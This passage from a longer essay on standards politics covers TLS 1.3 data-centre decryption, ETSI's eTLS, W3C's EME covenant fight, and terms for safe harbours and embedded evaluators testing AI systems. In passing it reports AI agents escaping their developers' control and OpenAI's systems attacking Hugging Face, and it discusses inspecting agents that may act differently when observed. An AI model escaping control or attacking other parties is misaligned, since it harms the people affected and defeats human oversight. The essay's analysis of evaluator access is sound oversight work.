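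Some critics thought the operators should stay on TLS 1.2. Tim Bray (2017) quoted the security researcher Stephen Checkoway, who argued that TLS 1.2 supported the operators' use and was secure when used correctly. It did not make forward secrecy mandatory, but the operators were asking to give that up anyway. Fenter replied that staying on TLS 1.2 would not work for long. Some mobile devices had already stopped offering RSA in TLS 1.2, and after researchers found serious flaws in older versions in 2014, the card industry took less than a year to require a plan for moving off them.

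Fenter was right about the direction, but the change came slowly. *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in (D)TLS 1.2* (Aviram, 2025), a working group draft as of June 2025, would deprecate RSA key exchange in TLS 1.2. Operators had more than eight years between the Seoul meeting and that date to change their systems.

The operators overstated the regulatory argument. By Fenter's own account, passive decryption is one of several tools for detecting insider abuse, and card data rules call for decryption only if a company's strategy includes inspecting the contents of packets. The rules require monitoring, and these companies had built theirs around passive decryption. The operators' argument that they need decryption to find faults is stronger. A proxy can show only the traffic that passes through it, but a fault may appear between any two of thousands of machines, and adding a proxy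 at each point would introduce more faults.

### Two policies on surveillance

The IETF already had two policies that bore on the request. RFC 2804, from 2000, records its decision not to consider requirements for wiretapping when it writes standards. Wiretapping, as the RFC defines it, means delivering a communication to a third party under four conditions:

- The sender doesn't know about the third party.
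- None of the recipients know about the delivery.
- The sender would normally expect only the recipients, or people bound to secrecy, to see the information.
- The third party deliberately targets the communication because of who is sending or receiving it.

In Prague, Fenter, Green and colleagues quoted this definition in *Impact of TLS 1.3 on Enterprise Network Operations* (2017). They argued that static Diffie-Hellman falls outside it because the server accepts and uses the key manager's key, so one of the parties knows about and enables the decryption. They added that an endpoint can always share its secrets, so the remaining problem was "strictly an engineering problem".

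This seems to be a correct reading of RFC 2804. But under that definition, access is not wiretapping if one side knows about it, and the opponents were worried about the other side. This matters a great deal when the client belongs to someone else, but not when a bank decrypts traffic between two of its own servers, because the bank is then on both sides. RFC 2804 also favours describing wiretapping methods openly so that people can review them, so even a proposal that met the definition could have been described publicly without becoming a standard.

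RFC 7258 was published in 2014, the year after Edward Snowden disclosed mass surveillance by the NSA and its partners. It calls pervasive monitoring (widespread and often covert surveillance) an attack, whatever the motive, and commits the IETF to designing protocols that make it harder where possible. Stephen Farrell, who co-wrote it, became the most persistent opponent of the data centre proposals. Fenter wanted the IETF to amend the RFC, because monitoring everything on a company's own network is often legitimate. In some applications, he wrote, analysts can solve an outage quickly only if they were already recording everywhere.

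The text gave him some support, since it also says that making networks unmanageable is not an acceptable outcome. It leaves the balance to be worked out case by case. The working group therefore had a strong presumption against features that would help mass surveillance, but no rule that settled what a company could do with traffic between its own machines.

### Prague and London

The working group debated the static draft in Prague on 19 July 2017, and the chairs then asked for a hum on whether to work on visibility in the data centre. Housley (2017) reported that the room was evenly split. He wished the chairs had also asked about an extension that both client and server would have to agree to, because many speakers seemed to consider that a significant difference. His suggestion is close to Resnick's advice on humming.

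*Strengthening Internet Security and Accommodating Data Center Requirements* (2017), a personal view published by the IETF that September, said the static proposal was unlikely to get further consideration. The post suggested alternatives such as adapting IPsec, which encrypts traffic at a lower layer, or designing a separate protocol for more than two parties. It also pointed out that nothing prevented operators from using static keys without an RFC.

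Housley and Ralph Droms, another co-author of the static draft, then wrote up the opt-in idea (Housley and Droms (2017), in *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter*). In their revised version of March 2018, a connection works as follows:

1. A key manager creates a key pair. It gives the private key to the authorised inspectors and the public key to the server.
2. The client adds an empty field to its first message, to show that it is willing to let others decrypt the session. If it leaves the field out, the server must not use the extension.
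3. The server creates a fresh key pair for this session. It combines its new private key with the inspectors' public key to make a wrapping key, as in any Diffie-Hellman exchange.
4. The server encrypts the session's secrets with the wrapping key and puts the result in its reply, together with its new public key.
5. An inspector combines the inspectors' private key with the server's new public key, recovers the wrapping key, and decrypts the session.

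The client and anyone watching the connection being set up now know that somebody else may read the session. But Housley and Droms conceded that the extension "does not guarantee any particular scope" for distributing the inspectors' private key, so a client could agree to inspection without learning who would do it. The session would also lack forward secrecy until everyone, including the inspectors, had deleted the relevant secrets.

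The group didn't discuss this draft at its November 2017 meeting in Singapore because the draft's authors couldn't attend. The group wasn't hostile to middleboxes in general, and at that meeting it showed strong support, by humming, for changes to help TLS 1.3 connections get through faulty ones (IETF, 2017).

The chairs gave the draft half an hour at the London meeting in March 2018. In *TLS@IETF101 Agenda Posted*, Farrell (2018) objected to giving it any time and called the word "visibility" a euphemism. He later collected messages from about 20 opponents on the mailing list, including cryptographers who had analysed TLS 1.3 and a man who had worked for several payment companies and thought it disingenuous to call this an industry need. Salowey (2018), one of the chairs, replied that Prague had not produced consensus to stop discussing the topic. Farrell said he had never claimed it had.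 The question in Prague had been whether to do any work of this kind, so he thought the lack of consensus meant that the group was not doing any.

Farrell's argument was stronger. A working group needs consensus to start something, so a tie leaves things as they are. This gave opponents the same advantage that supporters of pure ML-KEM would gain years later, once the group had adopted their draft. Salowey's decision still seems reasonable, because Housley and Droms had not yet had a chance to present the new draft, which answered an objection raised in Prague.

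According to the IETF (2018) minutes, supporters at the 19 March session said that Housley and Droms had listened to the criticism and found a solution that protected privacy on the open internet. Ted Lemon asked whether the key manager could give the key to more than one party, and was told that it could. He warned that governments might require operators to share keys within their territory. The only defence he could foresee was to tell the client who every listener was, which would complicate the design. Gillmor asked whether the client could know who would get the key. It could not, though the proponents were willing to revisit this.

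Kathleen Moriarty, then an Area Director, looked for a compromise. She asked whether the design could be limited to connections between servers in a data centre, with connections from outside clients always ending at the boundary. The presenters rejected this because some companies had clients that were not load balancers. They had already mentioned a shop's payment terminal as an example.

This answer badly weakened the proposal. The slides in Prague had described static keys as "for use within the datacenter only", but the proponents now wanted an extension that reached clients outside, where it looked dangerous. Limiting the extension to the data centre would not have won over everyone either, because it looked unnecessary there. Benjamin Kaduk asked why a company that controlled both ends needed to negotiate anything inside TLS, when it could agree on the arrangement separately. David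 Schinazi asked what the point was if browsers didn't want to implement the extension.

The chairs called for a hum and found "no consensus to adopt", so the authors would have to go to the Area Directors if they wanted to continue. Two days later, according to the minutes of another IETF session, the crowd rejoiced at news of the approval of TLS 1.3, which had no exception for data centres.

### A rival profile at ETSI

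In October 2018, seven months after the London meeting, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published its own answer as part 3 of a "Middlebox Security Protocol". The document was a profile for controlling access in enterprise networks and data centres. Gillmor found its mechanism very similar to the static draft and wrote that it addressed none of the concerns raised at the IETF.

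A venue shift means taking a proposal to another standards body after one has refused it. ETSI could not make browsers change, but it didn't need to, because static Diffie-Hellman requires changes only to the server and the monitoring devices. The refused proposal lacked a published specification that vendors could implement and cite, and ETSI could supply one.

The opt-in extension would have been much harder to take elsewhere than the static-key design, which left the client uninformed. Clients had to implement the extension, and browser developers could have ignored an ETSI document as easily as they had resisted the IETF draft. This doesn't prove that the IETF should have adopted the extension, since some operators might have preferred static keys anyway for the advantages Fenter had listed, such as putting no extra load on servers. But by refusing both designs, the working group lost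 its chance to set conditions on the static-key design, which could go ahead without its approval.

Most servers using the ETSI profile would carry a label in their certificate, the file that proves a server's identity, to show that others could read the traffic. Ordinary clients would not recognise the label, so their users would not know. An annex also suggested that some servers might use nearly static keys without a label.

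ETSI first called the protocol Enterprise TLS, or eTLS. The IETF also objected to this name, because people might take the protocol for a version of TLS with the same guarantees, and ETSI renamed it Enterprise Transport Security. The technical identifier for the certificate label still contains "etls". The IETF couldn't stop ETSI from writing the profile, but it could object to ETSI using a name whose reputation the IETF had built.

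In December 2018, Gillmor proposed requiring clients to disconnect if they saw the label. To catch unlabelled servers, the proposal recommended that clients with enough memory remember the public value each server sent and disconnect if it appeared twice. Clients should wait until the handshake was complete before disconnecting. Otherwise an attacker could replay a server's old value to someone's device and learn from an early disconnection that the device had recently visited that server.

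The two rules work against each other. A client can detect the label easily and reliably, but to detect a repeated value it has to remember earlier values, and the check fails if the server changes its key between visits. An operator who disclosed the inspection would lose every connection from clients that followed the proposal, while one who hid it might not, which gives operators a reason to leave the label off.

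The draft was only an individual proposal, due to expire in June 2019. In it, Gillmor wanted to forbid servers from reusing their public values. The revision of TLS 1.3 that the chairs cited in the ML-KEM dispute would also forbid reuse, but for other reasons. Under that rule, a server with a static key would no longer conform to TLS 1.3, but it would still connect to any client that didn't check for reuse.

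NIST had taken a different approach since 2017. That May, its cybersecurity centre held a discussion with representatives of finance, manufacturing, health care and government, and found that they had similar needs. They commonly shared RSA keys for as long as the matching certificates lasted, so a central manager that replaced static keys automatically would be safer. The centre planned to build a working example with unmodified TLS 1.3 and describe it in a practice guide. The guide it later published, SP 1800-37, covers Diffie-Hellman keys with a limited lifetime. It also covers the export of session keys, which Green and colleagues had thought too cumbersome for a large company.

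There is little public evidence that companies adopted the ETSI profile. It is meant for private networks, where outsiders can't count the servers that use it, and a company can reuse a key without following ETSI's text. The IETF's refusal succeeded most clearly in the standard itself, which never offered static keys as an approved option. The refusal isn't evidence that companies stopped inspecting their traffic, and they probably continued to do so.

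The working group has not rejected every tool for reading TLS traffic. In 2025, its *Transport Layer Security (tls) Internet Drafts* included a common format for logging session secrets, intended only for systems where TLS protects nothing but test data. This limit depends on operators following it, as it did with static keys, but most participants accepted the format's purpose.

### Terms for inspecting AI systems

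Many AI safety proposals seek the kind of access that the designers of TLS resisted. They would let a developer, an outside evaluator or a regulator see what an AI agent did, including its messages to other people and systems. Fenter's point about the suspected employee is a good argument for this access. If an agent may be malfunctioning or misbehaving, its own report is poor evidence, and someone needs a record that the agent doesn't control. The TLS case can therefore help in working out the terms of inspection, but it isn't a reason for AI standards to refuse it.

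With a static key, anyone with a copy could read every session until the operator replaced the key. The opt-in extension still let a key manager pass its private key to an unlimited number of parties. A standard for inspecting agents could instead require a separate grant for each inspector and each investigation, with an end date and a record of use. It should also separate permission to read from permission to act, because an evaluator who needs to read an agent's messages doesn't need credentials to send messages in its name.

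An agent's operator can consent to inspection for itself, but not for the customer, patient or other company the agent may be dealing with. The empty field in the TLS extension would have indicated to the other party's software only that somebody might be reading. Lemon and Gillmor were right to ask for more, and an AI standard should let the other party find out who has access and for what purpose. Investigators may have good reason not to alert the agent, for example when they test whether it behaves differently under observation. A standard can allow for that without hiding the inspection from the people involved.

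The operators described where they intended to use static keys, but their critics pointed out that the keys would work anywhere. A logging interface built for safety evaluators has the same problem, because a government could use it to watch dissidents, or a company to watch staff. A developer could set some technical limits, such as encrypting records so that only a named evaluator can open them, or letting evaluators run their checks on its premises without taking the data away. Where only a contract or a law can restrict access to its intended purpose, the standard should state this plainly. The proponents in London lost support when their intended use proved wider than the proposal's name suggested.

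Before refusing a request, drafters should find out what the requesters could do without the standard. The data centre operators already controlled the servers, so a refusal denied them endorsement and vendor support, but they could still reuse keys, and ETSI soon published a specification for doing so. A company that runs its own AI agents is in much the same position. It can keep whatever records it likes, and if a standards body rejects its format, a worse one may appear elsewhere.

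An outside evaluator or regulator usually controls neither end of the conversation. If a standards body rejects their request, they can't use a copied key instead. They can then read the conversation only if the developer agrees or a law compels access.

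## Copy protection in HTML and legal protection for researchers

An outside evaluator of an AI system usually can't test it without the developer's help. When browsers began to include copy protection, security researchers didn't need such help because the software was on their own computers, but taking it apart might be illegal under US law. Between 2013 and 2017 the W3C argued over whether to write a standard for connecting web pages to this software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, tried to get the companies that wanted the standard to promise not to sue researchers.

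### How a protected film plays in a browser

A streaming company encrypts a film and puts the file on its servers. Any browser can download the file, but a viewer needs a key to watch it. This kind of copy protection is called digital rights management (DRM). The W3C's specification, Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), calls each DRM product a key system. The main ones are Google's Widevine, Microsoft's PlayReady and Apple's FairPlay. Each has a content decryption module, which is closed software that runs in or alongside the browser and sometimes relies on the device's hardware.

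With EME, playback works like this:

1. The page asks the browser whether it supports a particular key system, such as Widevine, for the video formats the page wants to use.
2. The browser starts loading the film, finds that it is encrypted, and gives the page some data from the file, usually including an identifier for the key.
3. The page passes this data to the decryption module, which produces a licence request.
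4. The page sends the request to the streaming company's licence server. The page doesn't need to understand the request.
5. The server checks that the viewer has paid and returns a licence. The licence contains the key, in a form that only the module can open, and conditions such as an expiry time.
6. The page hands the licence to the module, which decrypts the film. Some modules return the decrypted video to the browser, while others display it themselves so that the browser never handles it.

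The W3C specified the functions the page calls and the messages the browser passes back. It also specified Clear Key, a simple key system in which the page itself handles the keys, and required every EME browser to support it. The companies kept the rest proprietary, including the modules, the contents of requests and licences, and the terms on which a browser maker can get a module.

The W3C therefore insisted in 2016 that EME "is not a DRM standard", because EME only defines a common way to find a DRM system and communicate with it. This is accurate, but it means that EME provides only half of the interoperability people expect from a web standard. A streaming company can write one page for several browsers, but a programmer who writes a new browser and implements the full specification still can't play the company's films without a module from one of a few large companies.

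### What the covenant would have changed

EFF objected in 2013, when the W3C was deciding whether the HTML group's charter should cover protected video. The Director, Tim Berners-Lee, allowed the work to go ahead. Later, when the charter of the group writing EME came up for extension, EFF filed another formal objection but offered to stop opposing EME if the W3C's members accepted a covenant, a binding promise about how they would use the law.

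The relevant laws were section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 and its equivalents elsewhere. Section 1201 prohibits circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and distributing tools designed for that purpose. Section 1203 lets anyone injured by a violation sue. In 2010, a federal appeals court that covers California held that a plaintiff doesn't have to show that anyone infringed a copyright.

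This is a problem for security researchers because a decryption module, like other software, may have a bug that lets a malicious page take over a computer, or it may leak what people watch. To find out, a researcher may have to defeat the protections around the module, and a court could treat that as circumvention even if the researcher never copies a film. The statute's exceptions for encryption research and security testing are narrow and come with conditions. In 2001 the recording industry warned Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, that he could face a lawsuit if he presented a paper on flaws in a system for protecting music. He withdrew the paper from one conference and presented it at another months later, after EFF had gone to court on his behalf.

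Under the covenant, as EFF described it, members could not use anti-circumvention law in connection with EME "except in combination with another cause of action". They would have kept every other legal right. Suppose that three people break the same module:

- One decrypts a film, posts it online and gets sued for copyright infringement. The member can add a claim for circumvention.
- One finds a flaw, reports it and publishes a description. The member has no other claim, so it can't sue.
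- One sells a program that adds spoken descriptions to films for blind viewers. The member can't sue unless it can show that the seller broke some other law.

James Pitts of the Ethereum Foundation, a W3C member that opposed EME, described the covenant as "non-aggression" towards security researchers (Pitts (2017), in *Statement Objecting To EME as a W3C Recommendation*). EFF also wanted it to cover archivists, people who make video accessible and new companies with competing products. Including competitors helps to explain why companies resisted. A film studio might have little reason to sue a researcher who reports a bug, but it cares a great deal about who may sell a player. The version that members voted on differed from the one EFF had published, so outsiders can't tell exactly how broad a promise the members rejected.

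EFF pointed out that the W3C already had a model for this in its royalty-free patent commitments, which stop a company from helping to write a standard and then demanding patent royalties from those who implement it. The covenant would have applied the same approach to a different legal right, but it would have bound only the companies that accepted it. A studio outside the W3C could still have sued, and a federal prosecutor could still have brought criminal charges.

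### How the W3C decided

The W3C set up a task force that spent several months on the covenant, and presented the proposal to its Advisory Committee in March 2016. According to the W3C, a large majority of members rejected both EFF's text and a slightly different version from another member. Berners-Lee and the W3C's management then let the work continue.

EFF's representative, Cory Doctorow, asked the EME working group to take up the covenant before it finished its work. The group's chair, Paul Cotton of Microsoft, ruled that the covenant was outside the group's charter. The W3C defended him by saying that members had already discussed the matter at length elsewhere, which was true. But those discussions were confidential and the working group's proceedings were public, so the ruling kept the most contested question out of the specification's public record. The W3C also proposed an interest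 group on technology and policy. EFF rejected this as a substitute because the interest group could not bind anyone and would not report until long after EME was finished.

In July 2017 Berners-Lee overruled the remaining objections and approved EME without a covenant. EFF then filed what it called the first appeal against the Director in the W3C's history, which sent the decision to a vote of the members. The result, in September, was 58.4 percent for publishing EME as a Recommendation, 30.8 percent against and 10.8 percent abstaining. Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved* gives the counts as 108, 57 and 20 out of 185. Fewer than half of the W3C's members voted. EFF resigned on the day of the result.

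The W3C didn't disclose how each member had voted, saying that it had asked members whether they wanted their votes made public and all had declined. Doctorow replied that, as far as he knew, nobody had asked, and that EFF would have agreed. The W3C had reprimanded EFF for disclosing the approximate proportions of an earlier vote. Although confidentiality can protect a small member from pressure by a large customer, here it also kept the public from learning which companies had refused to give up the right to sue researchers.

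The vote settled whether EME had enough support without resolving whether EFF was right about researchers. The W3C had partly conceded EFF's point in November 2015, when its Technical Architecture Group, which Berners-Lee co-chaired, stated that W3C policy should ensure that broad testing and auditing of the web remained possible. An IETF chair who followed Resnick's advice would have had to explain why the W3C could go ahead without such a policy, however many members were in favour.

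### The arguments for standardising and for refusing

EME's supporters compared it with the plug-ins it would replace. For years people had watched protected films through Adobe's Flash or Microsoft's Silverlight, large programs that ran inside the browser, had frequent security flaws and often had broad access to the computer. A decryption module does much less, so a browser maker can confine it. Mozilla ran Adobe's module in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limited its access to files and the network, and published the sandbox's code. The specification also has rules to stop sites from using a module's identifiers to track people across the web.

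EME could also improve accessibility. Because the film plays in the page's ordinary video element, the page can use the browser's support for captions and keyboard controls. Previously, each plug-in maker had to build these features separately.

Refusing to standardise EME would not have removed DRM from browsers either. Almost all browsers had already deployed EME by 2016. Without the W3C, the same companies could have maintained the interface among themselves, with less public review of privacy and accessibility. The data centre operators could also continue their work elsewhere when the IETF turned them down, but they needed a new venue more than the browser makers did.

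Opponents compared EME with a web that had no DRM. Pitts argued that DRM does little to stop infringement, since people who want a free copy can find one elsewhere, but does stop paying viewers from annotating a film or adapting it for someone with a disability. He also thought that a Recommendation would give security researchers, who examine the important implementations of web standards, more work to do and expose them to prosecution for doing it. EFF added that EME would benefit accessibility and privacy only if outsiders could check and improve the modules, which the law might forbid.

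The arguments for EME are convincing reasons to prefer it to plug-ins, but much weaker reasons to reject the covenant, because a promise not to sue researchers would not have affected the sandbox, the captions or the common interface. The best argument against the covenant is that the large companies might have left the W3C rather than sign it. That is plausible, but it shows how little bargaining power the W3C had by then. The W3C had begun the work in 2013 without any condition about lawsuits. By the time EFF proposed one, the companies already had most of what they wanted, and the W3C could offer them only its endorsement.

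### After the vote

EME has replaced the plug-ins. Adobe ended support for Flash in 2020, Microsoft ended support for Silverlight in 2021, and a W3C group has been working on a second version of the specification. Some of EFF's fears about competition were justified. In 2019 Google refused to license Widevine to Samuel Maddock, who was building an open-source browser for watching videos with friends.

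Researchers have found flaws in the modules, and no lawsuit over such work has become well known. This is weak evidence that the covenant was unnecessary, because nobody can count the studies that researchers decided not to attempt. Companies can also use the law without suing. In 2020 Google got the code-hosting site GitHub to take down copies of a program that showed how to decrypt Widevine's lowest level of protection.

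Legal protection has come mostly from the US government. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular activities from the ban on circumvention. An exemption for good-faith security research took effect in 2016. The Librarian later removed its limits on the types of device and renewed it in 2024. It now covers much of what EFF wanted for researchers, but the Librarian has to renew it regularly and cannot exempt people who distribute tools. EFF also challenged section 1201 in court on behalf of two researchers, including Matthew Green, the cryptographer who had posted the static Diffie-Hellman draft. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the section does not, on its face, violate the right to free speech.

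A W3C Council, rather than the Director, would now decide an objection like EFF's. This spreads out the power Berners-Lee had, but it would not by itself have given EFF a covenant. A Council can't easily impose a promise that the largest members refuse to make, and a chair can still rule a topic outside a group's charter.

### A safe harbour for people who test AI

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from legal consequences if they meet stated conditions. In 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed two kinds in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Under the legal safe harbour, developers would promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. The technical one would add a promise not to suspend those people's accounts for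 this testing. To keep companies from choosing only friendly researchers, independent bodies such as universities could help decide who qualifies, or researchers could appeal a suspension.

The legal half closely resembles EFF's covenant. The technical half deals with losing access, which EME researchers rarely faced. Google can't easily take back a decryption module already on someone's laptop, but an AI developer runs its model on its own servers and can cut off a tester in seconds.

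This difference mattered in 2024, when researchers asked the Librarian of Congress for an exemption from section 1201 to study bias and other harms in generative AI. The Librarian refused after the Copyright Office concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' terms and control over accounts, not from the ban on circumvention. An exemption would have protected researchers from a legal claim they seldom faced, while leaving developers free to ban them.

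Other protections are partial. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't bind private companies. In the EU, developers that sign the safety chapter of the code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their models. They also agree not to retaliate against those evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the models and publishing the results, as long as the evaluators meet certain conditions. This comes close to both halves of the 2024 proposal, although the code is voluntary and evaluators have to apply to the developer.

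Developers' own disclosure programmes first covered conventional security flaws. When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in 2023, it promised legal protection to people who reported flaws in its software, but it excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic later paid for jailbreaks, at first by invitation only. These programmes protect testers within the scope the developer sets. A researcher with an awkward question outside that scope is still bound by the ordinary terms, which commonly forbid bypassing safeguards.

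Outside experts who worked under contract got deeper access but had less freedom to speak. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from such contracts. Assessors needed OpenAI's written approval to publish. The contracts made the outputs of unreleased models confidential, and one clause made the terms of the contract confidential too. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that payment never depended on the results. Several assessors had published their work after this review. Still, an assessor whose report OpenAI blocked might not have been free to explain why.

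### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after several recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control, leading AI companies promised outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic began first, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started work. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this information and publish their reasoned conclusions.

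Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

Three weeks later METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. For this report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and say which conclusions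 depended on the redacted evidence, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

Redaction had mattered less in METR's pilot that spring, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it says otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The change of subject may explain the difference, since a company's rivals would especially like to know how it speeds up its research. Companies therefore have a real reason to keep this secret, but it is one of the subjects on which the public most needs outside evidence.

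OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It can ask for redactions and for delays before publication. The terms differ between assessors:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.
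- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI must approve its staff, sees the report before release and can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).
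- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked much like contract work.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answered that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Transluce will report its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the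 AI Evaluator Forum, which is at least a start.

Anthropic's arrangement gives evaluators broader access, but some of OpenAI's terms are better. The rule against redacting a finding because it is unfavourable is worth copying, and so is sending the full report to a committee outside the management. The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious defect, because those models may be the company's most capable and outsiders have no other way to examine them. Both companies' terms still improve on OpenAI's 2025 contracts, since evaluators can now tell readers what the company held back.

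### Access by invitation and a general right to test

A right to test released models would not replace these arrangements. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. An outsider with an ordinary account can't check that, even with strong legal protection.

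Invited evaluators can't replace independent ones either. Before METR's team started, SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR was too small and too closely tied to Anthropic to be a real check on it, and that it had no authority Anthropic could not revoke. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Gyges probably underrates what METR can do by publishing, since METR's account of the redactions came out even though it embarrassed Anthropic somewhat. But Gyges is still right about authority, because METR needs Anthropic's agreement to continue.

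Secrecy also makes it harder for others to catch an evaluator's mistakes. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warned that safety standards can't rest on opaque judgement because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. METR itself said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers would therefore benefit from a second group of experts who could look at the same evidence and disagree. Independent researchers can't do this for internal data, but they can for a released model, and they can choose questions that neither the developer nor its invited evaluators thought to ask.

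The two kinds of access therefore need different rules. For invited evaluators, a standard could require the company to give a reason for each redaction, set a maximum delay, and let someone outside the company decide disputes. For everyone else, it could require the company to promise publicly not to sue or suspend people who test a released model in good faith and report dangerous flaws privately first. The promise should still let a developer stop someone who steals user data, or who publishes working instructions for a weapon and claims it is research.

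A standards body would do best to ask for that promise early. The W3C gets its patent commitments when companies join a working group, before they know exactly what the standard will contain. A group that writes tests for AI systems could likewise ask every participating developer to protect people who run those tests on its models. Some developers might stay away, and the promise would not bind them. But developers that wanted a say in how the tests work would have a reason to accept. The browser makers no longer had that reason when EFF made its offer.

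## Encrypted DNS and the power of default settings

Browser makers had even more power in the dispute over encrypted DNS. They could use an ordinary software update to change which company answered their users' DNS queries, without the agreement of the users or their internet providers. The dispute was about the default setting, which applies when the user doesn't choose one.

Few people change such a setting. Android 9 let its users encrypt their DNS queries in 2018, but APNIC's *What does DoH really mean for privacy?* (2019) expected that hardly anyone would, because the option sat several menus deep. (APNIC is the registry that hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region.)

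### One lookup in three forms

Suppose a hotel guest opens www.example.com on a laptop that uses a resolver run by neither the hotel nor its internet provider. The laptop sends the resolver a 33-byte query for the site's numeric address: 12 bytes for a header, 17 for the name and 4 for the record type.

In plain DNS, the laptop sends those bytes unencrypted to port 53 on the resolver. A port is a number that identifies which service on a computer a message is for. The hotel and its provider can read the name. They can also answer in the resolver's place, and the laptop can't detect this because plain DNS doesn't authenticate the reply.

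The first encrypted standard was DNS over TLS, defined in *Specification for DNS over Transport Layer Security (TLS)* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2016). The laptop opens a TLS connection to port 853 and sends the same message through it.

DNS over HTTPS (DoH) puts the message inside a web request. *DNS Queries over HTTPS (DoH)* (Hoffman and McManus, 2018) lets the browser send the 33-byte message as the body of the request or encode it in the web address it requests. The resolver replies as a web server would. The exchange uses port 443, the same port as other encrypted web traffic.

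| Form | What the hotel network sees | What the internet provider sees | What the resolver sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DNS | The name and the answer, and it can change both | The same | The name and the address the query came from |
| DNS over TLS | An encrypted connection on a port reserved for DNS | The same | The same as in plain DNS |
| DNS over HTTPS | An encrypted web connection to the resolver's address | The same | The same, plus any cookies or browser details in the request |

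The resolver can read the name in all three cases, so encryption doesn't hide it from an internet provider that runs the resolver. DoH can give the resolver more information than plain DNS does, which is why Hoffman and McManus advise against accepting cookies unless a particular use requires them.

When the laptop connects to the site after the lookup, the hotel and the provider can see the site's numeric address and usually its name, because the first message of a TLS connection normally contains the name in readable form. Used alone, DoH therefore hides less from the provider than it seems to. An extension called Encrypted Client Hello hides the name, but the browser needs a key from the site, which it gets through DNS. Eggert and Gosu's *Mozilla TRR*, a set of slides from Firefox's maker, gives this as the main reason for wanting more DoH.

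### Why networks can't easily block it

A network operator can block DNS over TLS by dropping all traffic on port 853, without affecting web traffic. DNS over HTTPS (DoH) uses port 443, so blocking it the same way would cut off most websites. A DoH query can also share a connection with ordinary web requests to the same server.

Hoffman and McManus designed DNS over HTTPS with two uses in mind, one of which was to stop devices along the path from interfering with DNS. They wrote in the appendix on requirements that the protocol didn't need to support what networks infer from unencrypted queries.

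Network operators can still block the numeric addresses of well-known resolvers, though new ones keep appearing. An employer that manages its staff's laptops can also turn DoH off or install a certificate that lets its firewall decrypt web traffic. A hotel or broadband company can do neither, because it doesn't manage its customers' laptops. DoH therefore moved control of DNS from whoever runs the network to whoever controls the software on the device.

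### The choice the standard left out

A DoH client needs the address of a resolver. Hoffman and McManus say that it gets this address "out of band", meaning by some method outside the protocol, such as the user typing it in or the network supplying it. The client must not switch to a resolver outside its configuration, but the standard doesn't specify who should write the configuration or what should happen if the user does nothing.

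Leaving this out made technical sense, because a DoH query works the same way whichever resolver receives it. It also made agreement easier, but it left browser makers with the hard question of which resolver to use by default. Two months after the standard was published, the IETF's *DNS-over-HTTPS (DoH) Operational and Privacy Issues* (2018) acknowledged that it was "not at all clear" how browser makers would fill their lists of resolvers or what the defaults would be.

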